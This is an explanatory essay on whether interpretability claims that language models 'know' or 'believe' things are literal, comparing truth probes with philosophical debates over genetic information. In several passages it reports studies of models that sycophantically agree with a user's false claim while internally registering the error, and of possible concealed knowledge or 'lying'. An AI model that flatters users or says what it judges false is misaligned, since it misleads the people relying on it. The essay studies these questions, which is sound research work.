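# Are interpretability claims about what AI models believe and know literal or metaphorical?

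## What it means to say that a probe reads a model's beliefs

Interpretability research explains what an AI model does by examining what happens inside it. Much of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers often describe their results by saying that a model "believes" a statement or "knows" that its own answer is wrong. The evidence usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of a sentence, such as its truth, from the numbers the model computes while processing that sentence.

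In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions did follow. In the other half, a single change in meaning, usually from positive to negative, made the conclusion invalid. The model answered YES to all 1,200. Yet a probe on its internal states, trained only on problems with other logical structures, ranked a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one about 96% of the time.

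So on a spoiled conclusion, the probe's output amounts to "false" while the model answers "true", and it is natural to say that the model knows better than it says. Said of a person, this would mean that she holds a view and is keeping it to herself. Researchers dispute whether it means anything like that when said of a model. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades over a similar claim, that genes carry information, and have worked out several things it could mean.

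### What a probe measures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of computations called layers. Each layer updates a token's list using that list and the lists for earlier tokens, but not later ones. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token. For example, given the text "New Orleans is in", taken from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

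The model gets its abilities from two phases of training. In pretraining, a program shows it the beginning of a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and slightly adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) to make that token more probable next time. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights further. In its best-known form, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Neither phase rewards truth as such, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system can track the truth as a means to some other end, as humans evolved to get many facts right even though evolution favoured reproduction.

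To build a probe, a researcher collects statements that she has labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and records one activation per statement. She usually takes it from the end of the statement. Information flows only forwards, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain, so the activation at "round" in "The earth is round" can reflect the whole sentence and the activation at "The" cannot. The simplest probe is linear. It computes

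p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The model itself stays as it was.

This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have hundreds or thousands. Suppose "The Earth orbits the Sun" produces the activation (2, 1), "The Sun orbits the Earth" produces (1, 3), and fitting the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the true sentence, w · h + b = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so p is about 0.88. For the false one, w · h + b = 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so p is about 0.12. Moving an activation along w raises p, while moving it any distance along (1, 2), which is at right angles to w, leaves p unchanged. If other true and false statements also separate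 along w, researchers call w a truth direction.

The labels in this procedure record whether the statements are true, not what the model believes, because nobody has an independent list of the model's beliefs. In the first instance, then, p is a prediction of whether a statement is true, made from the model's activations by a probe outside the model. The same formula can be used to predict other things. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses it to predict whether a model is behaving sycophantically, and takes high accuracy to indicate only that the activation contains information predictive of that behaviour. People describe the probe as reading beliefs when the labels record truth, although the mathematics is the same.

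Villuri and colleagues explicitly use "know" in a minimal sense. On their definition, a model knows whether a conclusion is valid, at a given layer, to the degree that a linear observer can predict validity from the activations there. They also traced where this information failed to affect the answer. The model computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and YES's lead over NO was larger for valid conclusions than for spoiled ones 89% of the time. But YES scored higher on every problem, so the model always answered YES. Moving the cut-off by one fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This is quite unlike a person keeping a view to herself, because most of the errors came from a constant bias in the output.

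### How researchers came to speak of knowledge and belief

The vocabulary took hold in 2022 and 2023. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what models know as distinct from what they say, and to do it without truth labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ answering it "Yes" and x⁻ answering it "No", and searched for a probe that made the following quantity small:

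[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket penalises a probe whose probabilities for the two answers don't add up to 1, and the minimum penalises one that gives both answers 0.5. On average, the resulting classifier was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues then put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that a model would imitate the errors even though it internally "knows" better (the quotation marks are theirs). One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model, so its accuracy may have fallen because it coped badly with an unfamiliar kind of prompt, not because it gave answers it knew to be wrong.

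In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) again used labelled data. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics (for example, the true "hydrogen has atomic number 1" and the false "hydrogen has atomic number 34") and recorded activations of 4,096 numbers each from two 32-layer models. They trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on all topics but one and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. They mostly put "knows" and "believes" in quotation marks, but they also write, without quotation marks, that testing on an unseen topic forces the classifier to extract the model's internal belief.

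The models in both papers are long out of date, and Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe often did worse than chance on negated sentences. Researchers still use the vocabulary, though. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "internal belief" for what their probes decode from two large reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On easy questions, the probes could predict the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. The labels were the models' own final answers, right or wrong. "Belief" in this paper therefore means what the model is going to answer, whereas in Azaria and Mitchell's it means something that matches the facts. The two differ whenever a model is about to give a false answer, which is when people most want to know what it believes.

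Other recent authors avoid claiming that their probes detect belief, at least in the detailed text of their papers. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studies what happens inside a model that agrees with a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and concludes that the model registers the error and agrees regardless. In the method section, however, Pandey uses "lying" to refer to a linear signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, without claiming conscious knowing or intent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) limits its result to what a probe can decode and explicitly excludes belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

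### Why biologists say that genes carry information

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long molecule whose sequence uses four chemical bases: A, C, G and T. To make a protein, the cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), a related molecule with U in place of T. A structure called the ribosome then moves along the mRNA three bases at a time, while small carrier molecules bring the amino acid that corresponds to each triplet. For example, ATG in the DNA corresponds to methionine and TTT to phenylalanine, while TAA ends the chain. The finished chain of amino acids is the protein. Biologists call the copying "transcription", the protein-building "translation" and the table of triplets "the genetic code".

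These words have some basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) describes the genetic code as a regular rule that connects two quite different kinds of molecule, combines a few elements, and looks arbitrary in the way that words do, although how arbitrary it is remains contested. The genome of a fertilised egg also predicts much about the adult. Many biologists go further and say that genes instruct the embryo how to grow, and an instruction, unlike a mere correlation, can go unfulfilled. In the 1960s, for example, the drug thalidomide caused limb defects in unborn children without causing mutations. The genes were present and active, but the embryo failed to use signals that were supposed to control limb growth. Describing the harm this way credits genes with semantic content, meaning that they are about something or call for something, so there can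 be a mismatch between them and the world.

It is hard to say where this content comes from. Unlike a sentence or a computer program, a genome has no intelligent author, and nothing in the embryo reads it the way a person reads a plan.

### Where the two cases match, and where they differ

Both disputes concern words from human thought and language that scientists apply to a physical mechanism, and neither involves an obvious speaker whose meaning could settle the matter. Both mechanisms were also shaped by a process that improves things without foresight. Natural selection kept gene variants that helped their bearers reproduce, and training kept changes to the weights that improved prediction or ratings. The likeness is partial, since training does not involve a population of competing models, but both processes produce structures that are there because of their past effects. Some philosophers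 hold that a structure gets its content from this kind of history.

Some differences between models and genes make models easier to study. A researcher can ask a model whether a conclusion follows, which is impossible with a gene, but the answers are weak evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a model can answer a question about its beliefs without drawing on any internal record of them, since it only has to produce a reply that fits its training. In the logic experiment, the model's 1,200 replies carried no information about validity. Researchers can also inspect and alter every number inside a model, which is more access than biologists have to an organism.

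A reader is the part of a system that responds to a state and uses it. Cells contain a reader for DNA sequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the machinery of transcription and translation as a real reader, though it identifies none for any genetic message about a whole limb. For a truth direction in a model, the only known reader at first is the probe, which the researcher added. Further experiments are needed to find out whether any later layer of the model also uses the direction.

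The claim that models literally have beliefs is also more ambitious than the claim that genes carry information. Biologists who make the latter claim attribute content to genes, but not beliefs. A defender of literal belief in models has to establish content and whatever else belief requires.

### Three questions and three readings

"The model knows that the conclusion is false" runs together questions about content, attitude and evidence, and they can have different answers.

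The question of content is whether the activation is about anything. Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate pattern of activity a "representation". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the narrower philosophical use, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. The paper also distinguishes the vehicle (say, a direction in activation space) from its content (say, that a certain conclusion does not follow). A probe may identify a vehicle precisely without showing what its content is, or whether it has any.

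The question of attitude is whether a state with a given content is a belief, knowledge, or something else. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a system might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened, because it aims to bring one about, or because it is supposing one in order to reason about what would follow. The difference matters greatly for safety, and a classifier that detects only the content will miss it. Chalmers also distinguishes judgments active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which it would encode in its weights. A probe on activations could at most detect a current judgment. Showing that a model knows something requires more than showing that it believes it, since nobody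 can know a falsehood.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing a model to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim she is considering. The cases differ because everyone already accepts that the person has beliefs, so the scan only has to distinguish between them. Researchers cannot assume that a model has beliefs, and an accurate probe does not establish that it does. A failed probe does not show that beliefs are absent either, since researchers may have looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong pattern.

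The claim that a probe reads a model's beliefs can be understood in three ways. On the literal reading, the state that the probe detects has semantic content and plays the role of a belief. On the thin reading, the claim is true but describes only a correlation or a causal relation. On the fictional reading, the claim is not literally true but helps people reason about real causal facts. The thin and fictional readings are both deflationary. Villuri and colleagues' definition of "knows" is explicitly a thin reading. Philosophers take the same three positions on genes. Some defend literal semantic content, others think causal information is all biology needs, and others treat talk of genetic messages as a useful analogy.

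*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) adds a harsher option, on which attributions of mental states to language models are both false and inappropriate. It also distinguishes attributions that people would sincerely endorse on reflection from ones they make playfully, as readers do with characters in a novel. What a researcher sincerely means does not determine what is true of the model. A careful author can define "knows" in a limited sense even though the model does have beliefs, and an author who uses the word in its full sense can be wrong.

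In *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?*, Rathkopf (2026) doubts that choosing between literal truth and metaphor solves the problem. He argues that some psychological descriptions of language models can be literally true and still mislead, because ordinary psychological words carry assumptions from the human case about agency, stability, reciprocity and accountability. The logic experiment supports his argument. Even if the small model knew which conclusions were invalid, readers would be wrong to infer that it chose to withhold the verdict, because the experiment provides no evidence that it made such a choice.

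## Correlation: what an accurate probe shows by itself

The weakest claim about a successful probe is that the activations correlate with the truth of the sentences. This correlation means the activations carry information about truth in the sense that Claude Shannon formalized in 1948. Most people in the dispute over genes accept that genes carry information in this sense, but they disagree about how much follows from it.

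### Information as correlation

In Shannon's sense, a signal carries information about a source to the extent that an observer can predict the state of the source from the state of the signal. Smoke above the trees carries information about fire below them. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The sum covers every pair of a state x of X and a state y of Y. The term p(x, y) is how often that pair occurs, and p(x) · p(y) is how often it would occur if X and Y were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. The total is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

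Swapping X and Y leaves the formula unchanged, so this kind of information is symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with its entry's two authors. We can predict people's sex from their chromosomes, but a reader who learns that both authors are men can just as well predict that each has a Y chromosome. This doesn't mean that being a man instructs the chromosomes.

Correlational information also cannot be false. A low value means only that the correlation is weak, and a signal that is always wrong can still be fully informative. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle whose predictions are systematically wrong, and then reversing them. If the uncle were wrong every time and prices rose as often as they fell, his predictions would carry a full bit of information about whether each price will rise or fall. The reversed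 forecasts would always be right, even though the uncle believes the opposite.

Correlational information exists wherever two things are correlated, even if nothing produces the signal for a purpose or uses it. Tree rings are the standard example. Scientists use their number and width to reconstruct the tree's age and past climate, but the tree does not use them to control its growth or flowering. Mitochondrial DNA also carries information that cells do not use. It is more varied in African populations than elsewhere, which researchers have taken as evidence that humans dispersed from Africa fairly recently. An accurate probe may likewise detect information that the language model does not use, and its accuracy would be the same if the model did use it.

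### The parity argument

If genes carry information about the adult organism only in this sense, many other things carry it too. Proponents of developmental systems theory, which grew out of work by Susan Oyama in the 1980s and by Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray in the 1990s, made this point against the idea that genes direct development while everything else merely supports it. Differences in genes predict differences between organisms, but so do differences in the environment. Chromosomes predict an animal's sex in mammals, whereas nest temperature predicts it in many turtles. By Shannon's measure, nest temperature carries information about a turtle's sex just as chromosomes carry information about a mammal's. Because of this equivalence, which philosophers call parity, correlation gives no reason to say that genes issue instructions and nests do not.

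The school's worry was practical as well as logical. Once biologists describe genes as informational, they tend to treat other causes as background, and a gene starts to seem to have the same effect in every environment. People can also mistake the description for an explanation. Saying that a newborn's genome contains instructions for a "language organ" doesn't explain how a child without language comes to have it.

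Ulrich Stegmann has shown that "parity" covers several different theses, from the uncontroversial claim that development is interactive to much more contested ones. The version about Shannon information is hard to reject because it follows from the definition. Philosophers who think genes are special have mostly looked for the difference elsewhere, in how finely genes control their effects or in what natural selection favoured them for.

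A model computes its activations from the text, so the activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's truth than the sentence does. (Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.) Anyone who knows the geography can tell from the sentence "Tripoli is a city in Libya" alone that it is true. A probe's success therefore can't be interesting just because the activations contain information about truth, since the input contains that information too.

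How easily a probe can extract information is a fact about the model that a count of bits leaves out. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the trained weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights. So pretraining, not the fitting of the probes, had sorted these statements by truth.

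### What correlation leaves out

Biologists often want "genetic information" to mean more than correlation, and philosophers have listed the features of this richer, semantic notion. It is supposed to apply to genes but not to every predictive environmental cause. It is also supposed to help explain how an egg becomes an adult, not just help an observer predict what the adult will look like. Most importantly, a state with semantic content can be wrong or go unfulfilled.

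The thalidomide cases show why this last mark matters. By Shannon's measure, the drug only weakened the correlation between limb genes and limbs among the children exposed to it. Nothing in the formula makes one outcome correct, so anyone who says that the genes' instructions went unfulfilled needs a standard of correctness from somewhere other than the correlation.

Levinstein and Herrmann apply a similar standard to language models, using three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in doing its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The reversed predictions fail the second condition because the uncle buys stocks based on his own opinions, not his nephew's corrections. A probe's accuracy is direct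 evidence only about the first condition.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a probe labels 95% of a test set correctly, half the sentences are true, and the probe errs equally often on both kinds. Then 47.5% of cases are true sentences labelled "true", 47.5% are false ones labelled "false", and each kind of error makes up 2.5%. If the probe's output and the label were unrelated, each combination would occur 25% of the time. So

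I = 2 × 0.475 × log₂(0.475 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.025 × log₂(0.025 / 0.25) ≈ 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits

out of a possible 1. Bits fall off faster than accuracy does. On the same assumptions, the 71% to 83% that Azaria and Mitchell reported comes to between 0.13 and 0.34 bits.

If every true sentence in the test set is commonly believed and no false one is, the probe's output also carries exactly 0.71 bits about common belief. The same holds for any other property that coincides with truth in this set. The formula depends only on how often states occur together, so even perfect accuracy on this set would not favour truth over such a property.

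Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that could coincide, or nearly coincide, with truth in this way. They include being true and free of negation, being true and written in the style of Wikipedia, being true and socially acceptable to assert, and being accepted by the scientific community. Collecting more data rules out some of these properties but is unlikely to rule out all of them, because researchers can only use sentences they can label with confidence. They have to leave out contested sentences, such as "We are morally responsible for our choices", where truth might differ from consensus.

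### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found that this worry held in practice when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers. They took activations from the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers, trained ten probes for each topic and layer, and kept the best one. Accuracy on topics left out of training ranged from 69% to 97%. It was highest on a set about capital cities, which overlapped heavily with another set in the training data. The probes scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts.

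They then negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on the other topics, without the negated sets, scored 37% to 41% on negated facts and 43% to 56% on negated statements about companies. Five of the six results were worse than chance. Even after training on the original versions of the same facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies, the probes scored only 53% to 60% on negated facts.

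A score of 37% still carries about 0.05 bits of information, but the probe is wrong more often than right, as with the uncle. These probes had picked up some feature that goes with truth in plain sentences and tends to go with falsehood in negated ones. The reversal doesn't affect the number of bits, but it rules out using the probe to read off a model's beliefs, since the readings would be the opposite of what the model believes.

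The label-free method of Burns and colleagues did badly for a different reason. Levinstein and Herrmann used it to train probes on plain sentences paired with their negations. The probes met the method's demands for consistent and confident probabilities almost perfectly, yet their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest score possible because the method leaves open which end of the scale means "true". The explanation was simple. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect "not". Burns and colleagues had included a step to disguise the grammatical difference between the two halves of a pair, but here it didn't work. (Their own pairs were mostly longer and more structured, for instance film reviews followed by a verdict.)

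A better disguise might well fix that particular failure, as Levinstein and Herrmann grant. But they also show that consistency cannot single out truth even in principle. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as one that tracks truth.

### What later work repaired

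Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested how a probe could end up reversed. Suppose activations record both truth and how closely two things are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. The association is equally strong in "The city of Beijing is in China", which is true, and "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on plain sentences can rely on the association. If it is trained on both kinds, the association no longer helps, because it predicts truth in the plain sentences and falsehood in the negated ones.

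Marks and Tegmark tried this on three LLaMA-2 models, using short, uncontroversial statements built from templates. Training on statements together with their opposites improved performance on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly labeled over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. It is hard to think of a superficial feature that number comparisons share with Spanish vocabulary, so this is much better evidence than success on another dataset about cities. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were merely tracking probable text, and tried changing the model's answers by shifting its activations. They concede, though, that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot separate being true from being commonly believed or verifiable.

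A more exact account of the reversal came from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, in models from several families. One of its directions, t_G, tracks truth whatever the form of the sentence. The other, t_P, depends on polarity: it points towards truth in affirmative sentences and towards falsehood in negated ones. A simplified version of the model is

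activation ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · π · t_P

where μ is an average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Affirmative statements then separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. Whether a probe carries over from affirmative to negated statements depends on how far these two directions agree, which their dot product measures:

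(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the polarity part is stronger, the result is negative and the probe gets negated sentences backwards. If the two parts are equal, the probe can only guess. If the general part is stronger, the probe works. Bürger and colleagues report that a classifier that allows for both directions was about 94% accurate on 52 scenarios in which a model itself produced the false statements.

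Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the two directions through the 32 layers of a later Llama model, and their results fit the formula. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for 9%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, so they carried nearly a full bit of information, but with the sign reversed. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two shares were equal. In later layers, the general direction had the larger share, and the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal feature of how models encode truth.

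So the probes' failure on negated statements can be fixed, at least in the middle layers of a capable enough model. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes beat chance on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They argue that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann blamed on the probes was in the models. Beating chance is a low bar, but the trend with capability is plausible.

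Poulis and colleagues also found no stable truth direction for sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction so much that probes trained without the question worked poorly on statements with it.

Wide generalisation can also be evidence that a probe is tracking something other than truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. One kind was about fiction and included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as a true statement. Frodo never existed, so a probe that groups this sentence with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is tracking something broader than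 truth about the world, perhaps correctness by whatever standard applies to the sentence. The same probes fell to about 0.55 when used to detect answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a single direction can separate the examples in every dataset, but this doesn't show that an ordinary truth probe finds that direction.

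The label-free method has a successor too. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to 16 models using pairs of "safe" and "harmful" statements, for example "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They add "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and check whether the probe's four scores hang together. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

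CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

If the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.85 after the safe statement and 0.88 after the harmful one, with the remainder going to "No", the index is 0.77, a strong contradiction. If the probabilities of "Yes" are instead 0.92 and 0.14, the index is 0.20. In the dataset built from negations, "not" appears in about half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones, so a probe that merely detects "not" could not distinguish them. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control substantially shifted both measures in the larger models.

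This deals with the fault that Levinstein and Herrmann found, but only for a narrower purpose. Sadiekh and colleagues say they are testing a probe's consistency, not trying to make it more accurate. Even in the larger models, only 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with 75% accuracy or better. Their labels also mark statements as safe or harmful, not true or false, so a probe that tracked what is socially acceptable to assert, one of the alternatives to truth on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, would easily pass the test.

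### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task, using the activations for little more than identifying the current word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a new probe to predict these tags. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe can only memorise them word by word. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

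A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network did nearly as well on the control's meaningless labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. This result is one reason to prefer linear probes to the kind of network Azaria and Mitchell used.

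The method assumes that success on the control comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption because a type of probe that was the most selective on other tests scored 74% on the random tags, which made it the least selective by this method. Random tags still depend on which word is present, and activations encode the word's identity, so part of the success may come from information in the activations.

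A probe can be highly selective while tracking common belief rather than the target property, because common belief predicts the real labels and not the random ones. A comparison with random labels can therefore detect a probe that memorises, but not one that tracks common belief. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

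A control designed to test a particular rival explanation does better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed the controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so position alone does not explain their accuracy. The same approach works for truth probes, but each control tests only one rival explanation, and someone has to think of that explanation first.

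### When the probe and the answer disagree

Much of the talk of hidden knowledge rests on cases where a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) measured how confident the probe and the model were in such cases. They gave GPT2-XL and GPT-J yes-or-no versions of three sets of questions, and compared the probability that the model gave to the correct answer with the probability from a linear probe. If a model knew better than it said, the probe should be confidently right in many cases where the model is confidently wrong. Following earlier papers, they call this "deception", in quotation marks, and add that such cases would be necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

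Such cases were rare in two of the three datasets. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was uncertain. Sometimes the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was uncertain, and sometimes each did better on a different group of questions. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and its probe was right 88.6% of the time, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5% of the time. If the answers were just a distorted copy of what the probe reads, averaging them with the probe's output should not have improved accuracy.

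The exception was CREAK, a collection of true and false factual claims, where confident disagreement was common. But GPT-J's own answers there were right only 50.4% of the time, about chance, against 71.0% for the probe. Liu and colleagues phrased the questions in only one way, and they think a better phrasing would probably change the results, especially on this dataset. The comparison also favours the probe, which trains on many labelled examples while the model answers with none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets. Both models are small and old, so the proportions may not hold for current ones. The method still applies, and a gap in average accuracy is not evidence of concealment until someone has checked whether the probe and the model are both confident when they disagree.

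### Accuracy and belief can come apart

Suppose a model really has beliefs about 1,000 statements, and 80 of those beliefs are mistaken. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 92% when graded against the truth, while a probe that scored 100% would misreport 80 of them. Since training on truth labels pushes a probe towards 100%, greater accuracy can make it a worse guide to what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by choosing statements that their models very probably get right. Truth is then a fair stand-in for belief, but a truth detector and a belief detector give the same output on those statements, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy which one they have built.

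High accuracy can support the claim that training has arranged the activations at that layer so that a simple rule predicts whether statements of the kinds tested are correct. For this, the probe must be simple, the statements must be new to it and varied in form, and a model with random weights must fail the same test. The claim is enough for the thin reading of "the model knows". It also slightly supports the literal reading, since a model with no such arrangement at any layer would be a poorer candidate for having beliefs. But later layers may not use the arrangement, and to find out whether any of them does, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens.

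## Causal control: what interventions on activations add

If changing an activation changes the model's output, something in the later layers responds to that activation. An accurate probe alone can't show this. Philosophers of biology made a similar shift from correlation to control when they tried to distinguish genes from other causes, such as nest temperature.

### Information as the determination of sequence

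The idea of information as control goes back to Francis Crick, who wrote in 1958 that by information he meant "the precise determination of sequence", whether of bases in DNA and RNA or of amino acids in a protein. *Biological Information, causality and specificity* recounts that Crick saw protein synthesis as a flow of energy, matter and information, and thought the essential problem was how the cell joins amino acids in the right order. He did not use the word "information" to say that genes are about anything. Forty years later, in letters to the philosopher Gregory Morgan, he said that he had been thinking of Morse code rather than Shannon's theory, and that the word was only a convenient shorthand for a causal effect.

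Stotz and Griffiths, in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, call this "Crick information" and define it without mentioning DNA. A cause contains Crick information for a molecule if it makes a specific difference to the order of the molecule's parts. DNA qualifies, and so do other causes. Cells often cut stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene and join the rest, and for many genes they can do this in more than one way (alternative splicing). The proteins that select the pieces also help determine the sequence, and signals from the environment can affect which of those proteins are active.

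### How far the genetic code reaches

Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, asks what problem the idea of a genetic code solved. By the 1930s, biologists knew that proteins were chains of amino acids but not what put the amino acids in order. If other proteins ordered them, something had to order the amino acids in those proteins too, and so on without end. A template made of a different kind of molecule avoids this regress, but some rule has to connect its parts with amino acids. Godfrey-Smith thinks the word "code" is justified because this rule has a triplet structure and its pairings are largely arbitrary.

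They also limit it. He argues that genes code only for the order of amino acids, not even for the shape the chain folds into. Genes do help to cause camouflage and cooperative behaviour, but the content of a message doesn't include all of its effects. For example, if you order the extra-large pizza knowing that it will make the delivery late, you still haven't ordered a late delivery.

He supports this with a thought experiment based on an idea that biologists once took seriously. In it, genes are made of protein, and each serves as the template for copies of itself. The nucleus would hold a sample of every protein the cell needs, but no code. Yet once each protein existed, development, inheritance and evolution could go on much as they do now. Coding therefore belongs to one step in a long process, and cannot explain what distinguishes genetic from environmental influences on a whole organism.

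Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, makes the same distinction and describes how people come to overlook it. They know that there is a genetic code and that developmental biologists talk of signals, switches and master control genes, so they conclude that the information in those signals is encoded in the genes in the same sense. Griffiths calls this a "very bad argument" because it uses "information" with two meanings, but he finds something close to it in the writing of the biologist John Maynard Smith as well as in popular accounts. It is easy to make a similar mistake with language models. Moving an activation along a direction changes whether the next word is "TRUE" or "FALSE", and researchers describe the model as having beliefs, so the experiment seems to show that the direction encodes a belief.

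### Measuring control in bits

*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) quantifies how precisely a cause controls its effect. It starts from the philosopher James Woodward's view that one variable causes another if a suitably isolated manipulation of the first would change the second. That standard treats far too many things as equally important causes, so Woodward added that causes differ in how specific they are. A dimmer, for example, gives finer control over a lamp than an on-off switch does. In the ideal case, each setting of the cause produces a different effect.

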